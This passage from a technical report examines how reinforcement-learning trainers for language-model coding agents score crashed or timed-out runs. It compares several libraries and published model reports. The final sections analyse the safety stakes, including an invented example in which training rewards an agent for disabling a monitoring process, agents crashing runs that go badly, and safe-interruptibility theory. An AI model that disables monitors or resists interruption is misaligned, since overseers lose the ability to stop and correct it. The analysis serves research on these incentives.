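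Such zeros are hard to notice in an average. If the agent solves 40% of its tasks and the grader breaks at random on 2.5% of runs, the recorded success rate is 39%. The damage is more concentrated within groups, especially when the trainer discards groups whose runs all pass or all fail, as Chang and colleagues' trainer does. Suppose the agent always solves a task, but the grader raises an exception in 1% of runs. With eight runs per group, about 92% of groups contain only passes, so the trainer discards them. Each of the remaining 8% contains at least one false zero. All of that task's contribution to training therefore comes from groups with grader errors, and a correct run that receives the only false zero in its group has an advantage of −0.875.

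If the grader breaks on every run of a task, all eight rewards are zero and the same filter discards the group. The zeros don't distort the gradient, but the developer may conclude that the task is too hard and never repair the grader.

The remedy is to return a second value that indicates whether the reward is valid. The trainer then has to use that value in two places. Let $b_j$ be 1 if run $j$ counts in the baseline and 0 if it does not, and let $\ell_i$ be 1 if run $i$ counts in the loss and 0 if it does not. The advantage that reaches the update is

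$$A_i = \ell_i\left(r_i - \frac{\sum_j b_j r_j}{\sum_j b_j}\right)$$

Setting both to 0 for a broken run drops it, setting only $\ell$ to 0 masks it, and leaving both at 1 scores it as a failure. A programmer could produce the fourth combination by excluding broken runs from the group's statistics but forgetting to exclude them from the loss. In the earlier group of three passes, three failures and two crashes, this gives each crash an advantage of −0.5, a larger penalty than the −0.375 it would get if scored as a failure.

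### NeMo RL's flags and retries

In NeMo RL, NVIDIA's open library for reinforcement learning, a draft change (pull request 2207) proposes a separate mask for invalid rewards. Issue 431 in the project's public tracker concerns the same problem. The library's nightly documentation now includes a related option. According to NVIDIA's *nemo_rl.experience.rollout_manager*, an environment can flag a run for masking, and the setting that applies these flags, `mask_env_flagged_samples`, is on by default. The setting's documentation doesn't mention the draft, so it is unclear from the documentation whether NVIDIA merged the proposal or developed the option separately.

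It is also unclear whether the baseline is computed before or after the mask is applied. The same module has a setting called `masked_reward_policy`, which has no value by default. Its name suggests that it controls what happens to a masked run's reward, but neither the name nor the default shows whether that reward enters the baseline. The flag also helps only if the environment sets it. If a grader catches its own exception and returns 0.0 without setting the flag, the run looks like an ordinary failed attempt.

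When errors do reach NeMo RL as exceptions, it classifies them as infrastructure failures or data failures. It gives a prompt up to five attempts for infrastructure failures and two for data failures. For runs in NeMo Gym environments, it also allows three attempts to obtain a result that never arrived. By default it requests only the missing runs again and keeps the rest of the group. Each replacement gets a new identity so that it doesn't share a name with the original, which may still be running in the environment.

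NeMo RL sorts errors by where they arose as well as by type. It normally treats an exception it doesn't recognise as a data failure, because treating it as an infrastructure failure would mean retrying programming errors everywhere. It treats unrecognised exceptions from text generation as infrastructure failures, because the original cause, such as an inference server running out of GPU memory, can be lost on the way back to the trainer. Whatever the cause, another server might be able to complete the request. Sorting an error wrongly changes how many attempts a prompt gets, and so which prompts survive, but it doesn't insert a false zero score.

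Python raises the same exception whether the trainer's own deadline expires or code inside the run times out, so NeMo RL checks whether its deadline has expired before it labels the event a rollout timeout. It can also stop the clock while the GPUs that generate text are busy with a weight update, so that the update doesn't cause a run to time out. If the user sets no deadline, the trainer waits indefinitely.

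Readers can easily get a library's defaults wrong when they look for them in its source code. An earlier version of NeMo RL's retry class defaulted to one attempt for every kind of failure, while the configuration set five, two and three. NVIDIA's developers removed the defaults from the class because anyone reading it would have got the wrong number.

Metrics can treat failed runs differently from how training does. NVIDIA's *rollout collection* documentation for NeMo Gym lists a function that counts a failed run as zero when computing metrics, and another that reports how much of the input a score covers. A developer who drops crashed runs from training has good reason to plot the score that counts them as zero, because an average over completed runs can hide a rise in crashes or truncations.

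NeMo Gym also keeps failed runs in a separate file, and NVIDIA's *nemo_gym.rollout_reverification* describes code for regrading saved runs. The code treats only judge failures as recoverable, which fits the earlier distinction between grader failures and sandbox crashes.

### Stopping, retrying or filling the gap

Some libraries avoid scoring a crashed run as zero by stopping when an error occurs. One example is the Tinker cookbook, a collection of training code that the AI company Thinking Machines publishes for its fine-tuning service. According to Thinking Machines' *tinker_cookbook.rl.FailFast*, the default strategy runs the whole group at once and raises any exception immediately, which cancels the other runs. The failed run gets no reward, and the group never reaches the update.

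The cookbook also has a strategy that retries a failed run in a fresh environment, with a default limit of three retries. When the retries run out, it raises the exception rather than train on the runs that finished, to avoid what Thinking Machines calls partial-group bias. If a group of eight shares the three retries and each attempt has a 9% chance of crashing, about 1.3% of groups would fail, compared with 53% under the default strategy. Retrying keeps the group at full size but, like dropping crashed runs, still selects for runs that complete.

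SkyRL, a library from the Berkeley group NovaSky-AI, also stops by default when a run fails, halting the whole training step. With 512 runs per step, a failure rate of one in a thousand would interrupt about 40% of steps, and a rate of one in a hundred would interrupt nearly all of them. Pull request 1641 proposes an option, `skip_failed_rollouts`, that lets the step continue by replacing each failed run with a placeholder that has zero reward and zero loss.

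A placeholder makes sense if the trainer needs a result for every run it requested. NovaSky-AI (2025) merged a check on the output of SkyRL's run generator in August 2025, and a check of that kind could reject a batch with missing entries. The placeholder's zero loss removes the run from the update. But the trainer computes the baseline earlier, by averaging the group's rewards, and that average includes the placeholder's zero reward unless the code that computes advantages skips placeholders.

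In *SkyRL-Agent*, Cao, Li and colleagues (2025) describe a framework that adds agents and tools to SkyRL and other trainers. They used it to train a 32-billion-parameter software agent, with eight runs for each of 64 tasks per step. Their trainer masks runs that reach 32,000 tokens or 50 turns, and they state that the mask does not change the rewards or advantage estimates. `skip_failed_rollouts` probably works the same way, masking failed runs rather than dropping them.

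Cao and colleagues compare each run with the average of the other seven, as DeepSWE's trainer does. With three passes, three failures and two placeholders, the six completed runs have an average advantage of +0.14. The only remaining effect is therefore masking's weak incentive to complete the run.

For runs stopped by a limit, masking can even push against finishing. Suppose the trainer grades the two masked runs and their patches pass the tests. Their rewards of 1 raise the baseline for the other runs. Each submitted pass then has an advantage of +0.43 and each submitted failure −0.71, so the six runs in the update average −0.14. Masking favours finishing only when the masked runs have lower rewards than the others. That is always true when their reward is a zero placeholder, but not when a truncated run is graded with working code in its sandbox.

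### Errors that go back to the agent

SkyRL-Agent distinguishes two classes of failure inside a run. Terminal conditions, such as a full context window or reaching the turn limit, end the run. Recoverable conditions, such as a tool call that has incorrect parameters or that the software cannot parse, trigger corrective feedback in the conversation, and the agent can try again. Both classes mostly concern the agent's own behaviour, and these examples do not cover a container that dies during a run.

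Cao and colleagues trained an agent to research questions on the web. Its browsing tool used a second language model to summarise pages, but they had given that model too little hardware. Requests timed out and contaminated the runs. Reward dipped around step 30, and training recovered by about step 33. They concluded that trainers should give such tools enough capacity and mask abnormal runs.

In TRL, Hugging Face's training library, the trainer catches any exception a tool raises and gives the model the error message as the tool's response. The *TRL documentation* recommends raising an exception to signal an invalid action. That is reasonable, but a tool may also raise an exception because its server is down, and the agent would then read the connection error as if it were a result of its own command.

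### rLLM, verl and slime

According to the documentation of rLLM, the library behind DeepSWE, compact filtering removes failed trajectories before training, masks those that time out or exceed length limits, and reduces wasted compute. "Failed" is ambiguous, but it more plausibly means runs that ended in an error than patches that failed the tests, because removing every failing patch would leave the trainer with no unsuccessful attempts to compare with the successes. The claim about compute is also puzzling, because the sandbox has already run and the text has already been generated before the trainer masks a run. At most, masking saves the compute needed to process that run in the update.

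None of this establishes whether rLLM computes the baseline before or after it excludes a run. The training script in rLLM's *DeepSWE Software Engineering Agent Example* loads the two datasets and a configuration called `agent_ppo_trainer`. The script contains no filtering option, so someone who copies it gets whatever filtering that configuration specifies. The documentation lists the fraction of timeouts among the metrics to watch during training, which would show a gradual rise in this kind of masked run.

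rLLM runs on top of verl, the library that DAPO's researchers also used, according to Cao and colleagues' comparison of agent frameworks, so part of rLLM's behaviour may depend on verl's code. The clearest public description of how verl could handle infrastructure errors is a proposal, *Fault Management Module for Worker Group Recovery in Training-Inference Separation Systems*. The module would catch faults that occur while runs are generated or rewards are computed, reschedule the failed work, and let the user limit the number of retries. A reward fault would then lead to another attempt at grading instead of a zero. The proposal isn't evidence of verl's defaults, and it leaves open what happens to a run once the retries are exhausted.

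Slime comes from the group that released GLM-4.5. Chang and colleagues trained Rufus-Air with their own adaptation of slime. During the coding-agent stage, they label a run ABORTED if the sandbox fails to boot, the verifier times out or a connection drops. They state that the trainer removes these runs from the group before it computes advantages, so the runs don't affect the baseline. This is part of their own recipe, and unmodified slime may not do the same. *GLM-5* also describes dropping crashed runs, but again only in one developer's training.

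The label used by Chang and colleagues covers one failure that the agent can cause. If a patch sends the tests into an endless loop, the verifier times out, and the trainer would remove the run as infrastructure noise. Training would then put no direct pressure on the agent to stop writing such patches. DeepSWE's five-minute rule gives them a zero instead.

The same software also handles exhausted budgets differently at different stages of training. In the reasoning and coding stages before agent training, Chang and colleagues mask truncated answers. In the web-search stage, a run that uses up its budget without a final answer receives −0.1, while a wrong answer receives zero. Knowing all of a library's defaults is therefore not enough to tell how a particular model learned to treat its limits.

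| Software | Source and version | Recorded failures and their treatment | Does an excluded run count in the baseline? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeMo RL | NVIDIA, nightly documentation | Infrastructure and data failures retried; runs flagged by the environment masked | Not established |
| SkyRL | Pull request 1641, a proposal | Error stops the step; with the option on, a placeholder | Probably yes |
| SkyRL-Agent | Cao and colleagues, 2025 | Length and turn limits masked; bad tool calls returned to the agent | Yes |
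| Tinker cookbook | Thinking Machines, commit 1991897 | Any error ends the group; retries optional | No, since only complete groups reach training |
| TRL | Hugging Face, undated documentation | Tool exceptions returned to the agent as text | Does not arise, as the run continues |
| rLLM | rLLM, undated documentation | Length limits and timeouts masked; "failed" runs filtered out | Not established |
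| verl | Proposal 4381, undated | Generation and reward faults rescheduled | Not established |
| slime, Amazon's adaptation | Chang and colleagues, 2026 | Boot failures, verifier timeouts and lost connections removed | No |
| slime, unmodified | No default established | Not established | Not established |

A developer can run a small test to find out whether a given trainer drops errored runs before or after it computes the baseline. The test uses one group with three known passes, three known failures and two runs that raise an exception on purpose, with division by the standard deviation switched off. If the baseline is the plain group mean, each pass gets an advantage of +0.5 when the trainer leaves the errored runs out of the baseline and +0.625 when it counts them as zeros. In the second case, the trainer is scoring the errored runs as failures if their tokens contribute to the gradient,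 and masking them if they don't. Raising the exception in the grader instead of the sandbox would also show whether a handler there returns 0.0 for errors.

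## What the model reports disclose and what they leave out

Outsiders can almost never run that test because it requires access to the trainer, so for most released models they depend on the developer's technical report. Two influential 2025 reports, on the open-weight models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, give rules for answers that run too long or for tool calls that the software can't parse, but neither gives a rule for a run whose sandbox crashes.

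### Length and format penalties in Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5

The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (Bai, Bao and colleagues, 2025) describes how Moonshot AI trained a model of about a trillion parameters to write software and use tools. The sandboxes used in training ran on Kubernetes, which distributes containers over many machines, and the system supported "over 10,000 concurrent sandbox instances with stable performance". That figure describes capacity, and "stable" could cover very different failure rates. Yan and colleagues report that Amazon's service reached a similar peak of 11,858 sandboxes, yet about 9% of attempts to start an agent session failed in one campaign.

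The rule for long answers is clearer. Each training sample has a token budget that depends on the type of task, and responses that exceed it are "truncated and assigned a penalty". DAPO's researchers worried that such a penalty would punish sound reasoning, but Moonshot wanted shorter answers because, outside reasoning tasks, the benefit of a long answer often didn't justify the extra tokens. In the terms of Pardo and colleagues, Moonshot made the limit part of the task. Bai and colleagues don't say how large the penalty is or whether one budget covers all the turns of an agent's run. They report that the finished model still sometimes generates too many tokens on hard problems or when tool definitions are unclear, which can leave outputs truncated or tool calls incomplete.

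If a run is merely slow and still unfinished when the others are done, Moonshot's trainer pauses it and resumes it in the next training iteration. The sandbox has to survive the pause, and the report doesn't state what happens if it doesn't. To keep the GPUs busy while the model waits for commands, Moonshot moves heavy environments to separate services and runs many rollouts at once. The report doesn't state how long the trainer waits for a command or what reward the run earns if the command never returns.

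*GLM-4.5* (2025), from Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University, states that when the model gets the format of a tool call wrong, the trainer halts the run and "the trace will receive a zero reward". This scores the run as a failure for a mistake that is normally the agent's own. The rule is stricter than SkyRL-Agent's, which returns an error message and lets the agent try again. If the model gets 0.5% of its calls wrong, the GLM-4.5 rule halts about 5% of ten-call runs and 26% of sixty-call runs. It therefore teaches the agent to format calls correctly, but it also favours making fewer calls until the agent has learned to do so.

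An infrastructure failure could trigger the same rule. If the inference server loses its connection during a tool call, the software can't parse the incomplete text. A token limit can also cut a call short. The trainer may classify the result as a malformed call, a truncation or a server failure, depending on which check it runs first, and the report doesn't give the order.

Bai and colleagues describe a component for Kimi K2, called the enforcer, that restricts the model's choice of tokens so that a tool call always follows the required template. They present it as a remedy for errors during inference. The report doesn't establish whether the enforcer also ran during training. If it did, malformed calls would rarely occur and would need no penalty.

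The GLM-4.5 report doesn't state how overlong agent runs were scored. One of its experiments hints at how truncated answers were treated in written reasoning, but doesn't show what happened when an agent ran out of turns. The experiment compared two ways of training a smaller model: in stages with a gradually rising length limit, or at 64,000 tokens from the start. The shorter limits reduced the average answer length and hurt performance, and the final stage couldn't recover the loss. A penalty for truncation would produce this, and masking might too, since it favours completion when many answers are cut off. Dropping fits less well, because truncation rose under dropping in the Skywork and EasyPPO experiments.

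### Failures too rare to train away

The GLM-4.5 report also describes faults that occurred in under 1% of outputs, such as mixing languages or repeating text. Penalising these in ordinary training worked but used samples inefficiently, so the developers trained on a set of prompts likely to trigger them.

Crashes caused by the agent may be similarly rare. If one run in 500 crashes its sandbox, only about 1.6% of groups of eight contain such a run. Scoring crashes as 0 would then seldom discourage them, and only when another run in the same group succeeded. To remove the behaviour, a developer could collect tasks that provoke it, as Zhipu did for repetition, but *GLM-4.5* doesn't describe doing this for crashes.

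### The published objectives have no place for a missing reward

Both reports give a formula for the training objective that assumes every run has a reward. In *GLM-4.5*, the baseline is the mean reward of all the runs sampled for a task, so read literally, the formula requires a reward for crashed runs too. This isn't evidence that Zhipu scored crashes, because researchers usually write such formulas for the ideal case.

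The Kimi K2 objective shows that even the word "masked" can be ambiguous. For each sampled response $y_i$ to a problem $x$, the trainer reduces

$$\left(r_i - \bar r - \tau \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_i \mid x)}\right)^2$$

where $\bar r$ is the mean reward of the group, $\pi_{\text{old}}$ the model that generated the responses and $\tau$ a positive constant that limits how far the model moves. At the first step the logarithm is zero, and the update has the same direction as in GRPO without the division by the standard deviation.

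If the trainer masks a crashed run by setting its advantage, $r_i - \bar r$, to zero, the square of the second term remains. When updates from other runs make the commands before the crash less likely, this term pushes their probability back up toward its old value. Removing the whole expression for that run also removes this effect. The two methods are equivalent in the simple form of GRPO used earlier, but not here. The effect is probably small, but a developer using this objective would still need to state which quantity it sets to zero. The report doesn't describe any masking of crashed runs.

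### Discarding runs before reinforcement learning

Moonshot and Zhipu both discarded unsuccessful runs during supervised fine-tuning, an earlier stage in which the model learns to imitate example runs. Moonshot generated many of its examples with simulated tools that sometimes failed or only partly worked, and kept only the runs that another model judged successful. Some of those examples may therefore show an agent recovering from a tool error. Zhipu removed truncated examples and checked that runs with tool calls had reached the expected final state.

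It would be easy to cite these filters as evidence that the developers discard crashed runs, but discarding has a different effect here. The filter removes crashed runs and wrong answers alike, so a crash is no better than a failure. Let $R$ be 1 for a successful run and 0 for any other, including a crash. If a model trains on its own successful runs, the average update for a task is proportional to

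$$\mathbb{E}[R\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\tau)] = \nabla_\theta \mathbb{E}[R]$$

where $\tau$ is now a run, as in the earlier derivation. The right-hand side is the direction that raises success over all runs, with crashes counted as 0. Keeping only successes thus has the same objective as scoring crashes as failures. Dropping only the crashed runs in reinforcement learning does not, because the failed runs stay in the comparison and crashing lets a run escape it.

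The identity is exact only when the model is trained on its own runs. Zhipu comes close to this when it replaces its original examples with runs from the model it has just trained by reinforcement learning and then fine-tunes a new starting model on them. When the examples come from a different model, the trained model is only imitating runs that finished.

### SWE-RL grades text instead of running it

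Meta's *SWE-RL* (2025) describes training Llama 3 on the public history of software projects. The model receives an issue and the relevant code and writes a change. A simple rule sets the reward, for example by measuring how similar the change is to the one the project's developers made.

Going by that description, the trainer compares two texts and doesn't need to run the code, so there are no hung tests or crashed containers to discard or score as failures. The inference server can still fail, and an answer can still be too long.

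The method avoids missing rewards, but it can give wrong rewards that look valid. Suppose the developers fixed a bug by changing `<` to `<=`. A model might fix the bug by rewriting the whole condition in an equivalent way. That patch could resemble the official one less than a patch that copies the surrounding lines but keeps the wrong operator. A test suite would distinguish the two patches, as long as its sandbox worked.

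### Kimi K3 can recover a sandbox, but the scoring rule is missing

Moonshot's successor model, Kimi K3, is better documented. According to codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, a technical newsletter's account of the 47-page report, training and evaluation used 51,219,741 sandboxes. A failure rate of one in a thousand would mean about 51,000 failed sandboxes.

The account is unusually direct in attributing kernel panics and deadlocks in container sandboxes to "aggressive agents". A kernel is the core of the operating system, and containers on one machine share it, so an agent that crashes the kernel also ends the other runs on that machine. One machine type in Amazon's cluster has room for 21 sandboxes, and Yan and colleagues note that their containers also share a kernel. If one agent caused a panic on a full machine of that type, scoring all 21 runs as failures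 would penalise twenty agents for something they didn't do, while discarding all 21 would leave the agent that caused the panic unpenalised.

Moonshot moved to virtual machines, each with its own kernel. An agent can still break its own machine, but a kernel panic no longer affects the others. The sandbox software can also save a snapshot of the machine's disk and memory, which the trainer can use to recover when an environment fails. Saving a snapshot takes about 133 milliseconds and restoring one takes 49, so saving one before each of 100 commands would add about 13 seconds to a run, though disk snapshots can take longer as the written data grows.

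The same software can fork a finished sandbox and let the grader work on a disposable copy. If the copy crashes during grading, the agent's own sandbox still holds the evidence, and the trainer can make another copy. Chang and colleagues' design lacks this protection.

Moonshot's report claims that the machines can allocate up to 6.5 times their physical memory to sandboxes, since most sandboxes are idle most of the time. If many become busy at once, the host could run short of memory even though no sandbox has exceeded its own limit. A memory crash there is therefore weaker evidence about the agent than one in Amazon's sandboxes, which don't share memory this way.

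codepointer doesn't describe how the trainer scores a run that it can't recover. Moonshot has published the sandbox software, but it contains no reinforcement-learning code, so reading it wouldn't answer the question. It would show how to restore a sandbox, while the decision to retry, drop or score the run belongs to the separate trainer.

Moonshot lowers the token budget during training to produce versions of the model that think less. Its account states that an answer exceeding the budget gets a reward of −1, but doesn't give the reward for an ordinary wrong answer. If that reward is 0, a tight budget can make wrong answers more likely, as scoring crashes as −1 did in the earlier example. The length penalty doesn't show how crashes are scored, because a rollout can crash well within the budget.

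Moonshot used reinforcement learning to train nine teacher models, covering three domains at three levels of effort, and then trained a single model to combine their abilities. In that last stage, the combined model generates its own runs, and each token's reward is based on how its probability under the relevant teacher compares with its probability under the combined model. The reward doesn't depend on whether the task succeeded, so if a run crashes at step 80, the first 79 steps still have usable rewards. Whether crashes are dropped or scored as 0 therefore matters mainly in training the teachers, whose behavior the final model learns to copy.

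In the table, "Not stated" means the report's description of training contains no rule. "Not established" means the available description doesn't settle the point.

| Report | Sandbox scale | Command timeouts | Overlong responses | Malformed tool calls | Crashed runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Kimi K2 Technical Report* | Explicit: over 10,000 at once | Not stated | Partial: a penalty of unstated size | Partial: the format is enforced at inference | Not stated |
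| *GLM-4.5* | Partial: Docker sandboxes, no number | Not stated | Not stated for agent runs | Explicit: zero reward | Not stated |
| *SWE-RL* | Does not arise | Does not arise | Not established | Not established | Does not arise |
| Kimi K3, as described by codepointer | Explicit: 51.2 million in total | Not established | Explicit: −1 | Not established | Partial: recovery from snapshots |

Zhipu's later report, *GLM-5*, describes dropping runs lost to an environment crash, an explicit rule that its predecessor lacks. None of the five points is established for *MiniMax-M1* (2025), a report on a reasoning model, or for the latest reports from MiniMax and DeepSeek.

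### Closed developers

This report does not establish how OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, or the coding-agent companies Cursor and Cognition treat rollouts that crash during training, though they may have published something on the subject. Much of what developers write about failed runs concerns testing a finished model, so it matters which kind of document a statement comes from.

Anthropic's study of infrastructure noise, which the first section drew on, measured how memory limits change a model's score on coding tasks. An evaluation doesn't update the model, so counting a crash as a failure only lowers the score. The study shows that Anthropic can identify which attempts ran out of memory and knows that the limit affects the result. It doesn't show whether the company's training software records the same information, or what the trainer does with it.

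The behaviour of the tested models also doesn't reveal how their developers handled crashed runs in training. Some of the models tended to install packages until memory ran out. Discarding crashed runs would have left this habit uncorrected, but so would scoring them as 0 if the training sandboxes had enough memory that the installations never crashed.

Customer documentation for reinforcement fine-tuning services is another possible source. In these services, a customer supplies tasks and a grader, and the developer's software trains a model on them. The documentation might specify what happens when the grader raises an error. That would establish the rule for customers' jobs, but the developer could use different software or settings for its own models.

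Without seeing the trainer's code, a customer could also test how it handles errors. Suppose an answer may begin with either of two harmless words, and the model initially uses each half of the time. In one job, the grader returns 0 whenever the answer begins with the first word, and otherwise grades it normally. In a second job, the grader raises an error instead of returning 0.

- If the service scores errors as 0, the first word should disappear equally fast in both jobs.
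- If it drops or resamples the affected runs, the first word should stay about as common as before in the second job, because every answer left in the comparison begins with the other word.
- If it masks them after computing the baseline, the first word should decline in the second job too, but at first only about half as fast as in the first job.

These predictions follow from the formulas given earlier for dropping, masking and scoring as 0, and they assume that the service keeps running when graders fail. The customer would need to repeat each job to account for random variation. The result would again apply only to the service.

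### What silence permits

Zhipu mentions its rule of dropping crashed runs only in the second of its two reports, which came six months after the first. It may have introduced the rule in between, or it may have used the rule all along and thought it too minor to mention. The omission from the first report is therefore not good evidence either that Zhipu scored crashes as 0 at the time or that it dropped them.

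Even when one team states its policy explicitly, other teams at the same company may follow a different one. Two teams at Amazon both exclude runs without a verdict, but Chang and colleagues remove them, while Yan and colleagues retry and resample. A task's chance of staying in training therefore differs between the two approaches.

Published accounts probably overrepresent deliberate exclusion of crashed runs, although there is no way to tell by how much. A team that has built a system to detect and drop these runs has something to report, whereas a team whose grader returns 0.0 for every exception may not realize that it has a rule. Developers that don't disclose their practice therefore can't be assumed to do the same as those that do.

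### Facts worth publishing

A developer could settle most of these questions with a table of a few lines. The numbers in this example are invented:

| Failure | Share of runs, early and late in training | Treatment | Counted in the baseline? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox never started | 2.0%, 2.1% | Retried three times, then dropped | No |
| Sandbox lost after the first command | 0.4%, 1.1% | Masked | Yes, as 0 |
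| Tests timed out | 0.3%, 0.3% | Scored as 0 | Yes |

The first two columns give the failure rate by cause, the third shows how each kind of failure is treated, and the last shows whether the trainer computes the baseline before or after excluding a run. The table would reveal nothing about the model's architecture, its training data or the tasks.

An outsider could infer from it that the agent would be under almost no pressure to keep its sandbox working, because the trainer masks runs that lose their sandbox and such runs are rare. They would also see that these losses nearly tripled during training while failed starts stayed level, which makes a general decline in the cluster an unlikely explanation. The rise could have come from longer runs, which encounter more faults, or from the agent becoming more likely to crash its sandbox. Replaying some of the lost runs would help to decide between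 these explanations.

Most of the effort goes into recording the cause of each failure during training. The audit in the *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* examined only a sample of runs, which is enough for common failures, but measuring a 1% failure rate to within 0.2 percentage points would take about 9,500 runs. Software that labels the end of every run, as Chang and colleagues' does, can count failures across all runs. These counts are hard to recover later if nobody kept them, as with the runs that Pu and colleagues dropped.

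## Whether discarding failed runs prevents learned avoidance of being stopped

The treatment of crashed runs matters for AI safety mainly because of an argument about self-protection. If an agent loses reward whenever a run ends early, training might teach it to keep its runs going, and it might later resist a person who tries to stop it. The argument needs four premises:

1. Some runs end early during training.
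2. A run that ends early earns less than it otherwise would.
3. The agent's actions change the chance that a run ends early.
4. What the agent learns from crashes and time limits carries over to deliberate shutdown.

Premise 1 is hardly in doubt, since trainers routinely set limits and sandboxes fail. *Enter the Matrix* (2017), a paper on off switches for learning machines, asserts premise 2, that a reinforcement learner receives less reward if a trial ends early. But this holds only if the trainer scores the shortened trial. The paper also mentions turning learning off when someone presses the off switch, and discarding a crashed run has much the same effect.

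Discarding failed runs therefore removes premise 2 but not the other three, and it works only for failures that the trainer recognises. Interrupted runs still lose reward if the grader returns 0.0 for every exception, or if the sandbox hangs until the run times out and is scored. Discarding can also create the opposite incentive, because an agent that can tell a run is going badly may gain by crashing it.

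### Random crashes and haste

As with the quick and careful methods compared earlier, an agent can avoid crashes just by finishing sooner, which satisfies premise 3 without any self-protection. For example, if a sandbox has a 1% chance of crashing each minute whatever the agent does, the agent can lower its chance of a crash by choosing a 10-minute route to a solution over a 40-minute one.

| Route | Success if uninterrupted | Chance of no crash | Average reward, crashes as 0 | Average reward, crashes dropped |
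|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 0.65 | 0.904 | 0.588 | 0.65 |
| 40 minutes | 0.80 | 0.669 | 0.535 | 0.80 |

Dropping crashed runs makes the long route better, but scoring them as 0 makes the short route better once the crash risk passes about 0.7% per minute. An agent whose crashes score 0 would learn to hurry but not to protect its sandbox, because nothing it does makes any given minute safer.

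Moonshot deliberately trains models to finish quickly by shrinking their token budgets. ThinkPrune, a method described in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), does the same by giving zero reward to any answer longer than a cutoff and lowering the cutoff over successive rounds.

The result changes if the agent can prevent crashes, which is the case that worries safety researchers. Suppose a monitoring process causes all the crashes, and the agent can disable it by spending one extra minute at the start. If crashes are scored as 0, the long route then averages 0.99 × 0.80 = 0.792, well above the short route's 0.588, so training would favour disabling the monitor. If the trainer drops crashed runs, the long route averages 0.80 whether or not the agent disables the monitor, so disabling it brings no gain, as defenders of dropping intend.

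The incentive is usually much weaker than in this invented example. If completed runs earn $V$ on average and a fraction $d$ of runs crash, an agent that averted every crash would gain $dV$. If 2% of runs crash and half of the rest succeed, the gain is about 0.01, so a protective step isn't worth taking if it lowers the success rate by more than about one percentage point. Many crashes also happen too early for the agent to avert. In Amazon's campaign C, nearly all the logged failures came before the first command. As with selective crashing, the model must already take the protective action sometimes for training to reinforce it. In a coding sandbox, the most likely protective actions are good habits such as limiting a command's output or running fewer tests at once.

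### Safely interruptible agents

Theoretical work on this problem predates language-model agents. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) considers an agent that a person repeatedly interrupts while it is still learning. In the paper's example, a robot gets a reward of 1 for carrying a box in from outside and 0.6 for sorting boxes in the warehouse. It rains on half of the robot's trips outside, and the operator then shuts it down and carries it in. The average reward for a trip outside falls to 0.5, so the robot learns to stay indoors. Like the hurried agent above, it avoids interruption by choosing different work.

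Their proposal treats an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's own behaviour instead of an event in its environment. The agent has a base policy $\pi$, which chooses action $a$ after history $h$, and an interruption policy $\pi^{\text{INT}}$, such as "stop moving". The policy it actually follows is

$$\text{INT}^{\theta}(\pi)(a \mid h) = \theta_t I(h)\,\pi^{\text{INT}}(a \mid h) + \big(1-\theta_t I(h)\big)\,\pi(a \mid h)$$

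where $I(h)$ is 1 if the situation calls for an interruption, for example because the operator has pressed the button, and $\theta_t$ is the probability that the agent then obeys. A base policy is *safely interruptible* if, even with $\theta_t$ rising towards 1, it ends up behaving as well as the best policy for a world with no further interruptions. Such an agent has no learned reason to prevent interruptions or to seek them.

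Whether a learning method has this property depends on how it values the next step. Q-learning and Sarsa both estimate $Q(s,a)$, the discounted future reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$. After earning $r$ and arriving in state $s'$, they move the estimate towards different targets:

$$\text{Q-learning: } r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') \qquad\qquad \text{Sarsa: } r + \gamma\, Q(s',a_{t+1})$$

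Q-learning uses the best available next action to update its estimates, even if an interruption forced the agent to do something else. Sarsa uses the action $a_{t+1}$ that actually followed, so reward lost to interruptions lowers its estimates.

Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and Sarsa is not. Their counterexample for Sarsa has two states and a discount factor of 0.5. The agent can stay in one state and earn 0.9 at every step, for a discounted total of 1.8. It can earn 1 at every step by visiting the other state, for a total of 2, but interruptions happen there and force an action that earns 0. If the agent obeys them at least half of the time, visiting is worth less than 1.75, so Sarsa learns to stay where nobody interrupts it. Safe Sarsa, their slightly modified version, fixes this by drawing the next action for its target from the base policy instead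 of using the forced one.

The proof for Q-learning requires the agent to try every action in every state infinitely often, so it must sometimes ignore the button. One schedule that satisfies the proof has the agent obey the button with probability $\theta_t = 1 - c'/\log t$, with $c'$ between 0 and 1. With $c' = 1$, the agent would still ignore about 7% of button presses after a million steps, and a smaller $c'$ lowers that figure.

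### Why the result does not cover language-model agents

Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether policy-search methods, such as GRPO and PPO, can easily be made safely interruptible. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments, lists both Sarsa and policy-gradient methods as not safely interruptible, but adds that a simple modification sometimes fixes them.

The difficulty is clearest for GRPO. Q-learning can learn from the steps before an interruption because it estimates what the best continuation would have earned. GRPO uses only the final reward of each run, which a crashed run lacks. The theorem also assumes that interrupted agents carry on in the same environment and visit every state repeatedly. A crashed coding agent never reaches its next state, and no language model will visit every possible state of a software repository even once.

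Orseau and Armstrong warn in a footnote that removing interrupted histories is likely to introduce a bias of its own. *Removing Interrupted Histories Doesn't Debias*, a short post on the forum LessWrong, gives an example. One action is worth 1/2 and another 1/3 (ignoring a discount factor), but the second sometimes leads to a state where an interruption always occurs. After the trainer deletes those episodes, the second action appears to be worth 2/3, so the agent switches to it and makes interruptions more likely. The bias remains even if interruptions in that state are very common rather than certain.

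Dropping crashed runs gave the right answer in the 40-minute example because the crashes were unrelated to how well a run was going. In the LessWrong example, interruptions remove the less rewarding episodes. Deliberate interruptions are probably more like the LessWrong example, since people tend to stop an agent when something is going wrong. If the trainer drops those runs, the behaviour that led to the trouble looks better than it was.

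Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, extended the theory to any change between the action an agent chooses and the action that takes effect. They concluded that an agent's response to such a change depends on the objective its training method optimises. Q-learning and a version of Sarsa close to Safe Sarsa produce agents that act as if the change did not exist. Methods that maximise total reward produce agents that take the change into account and will work around it if that increases their reward.

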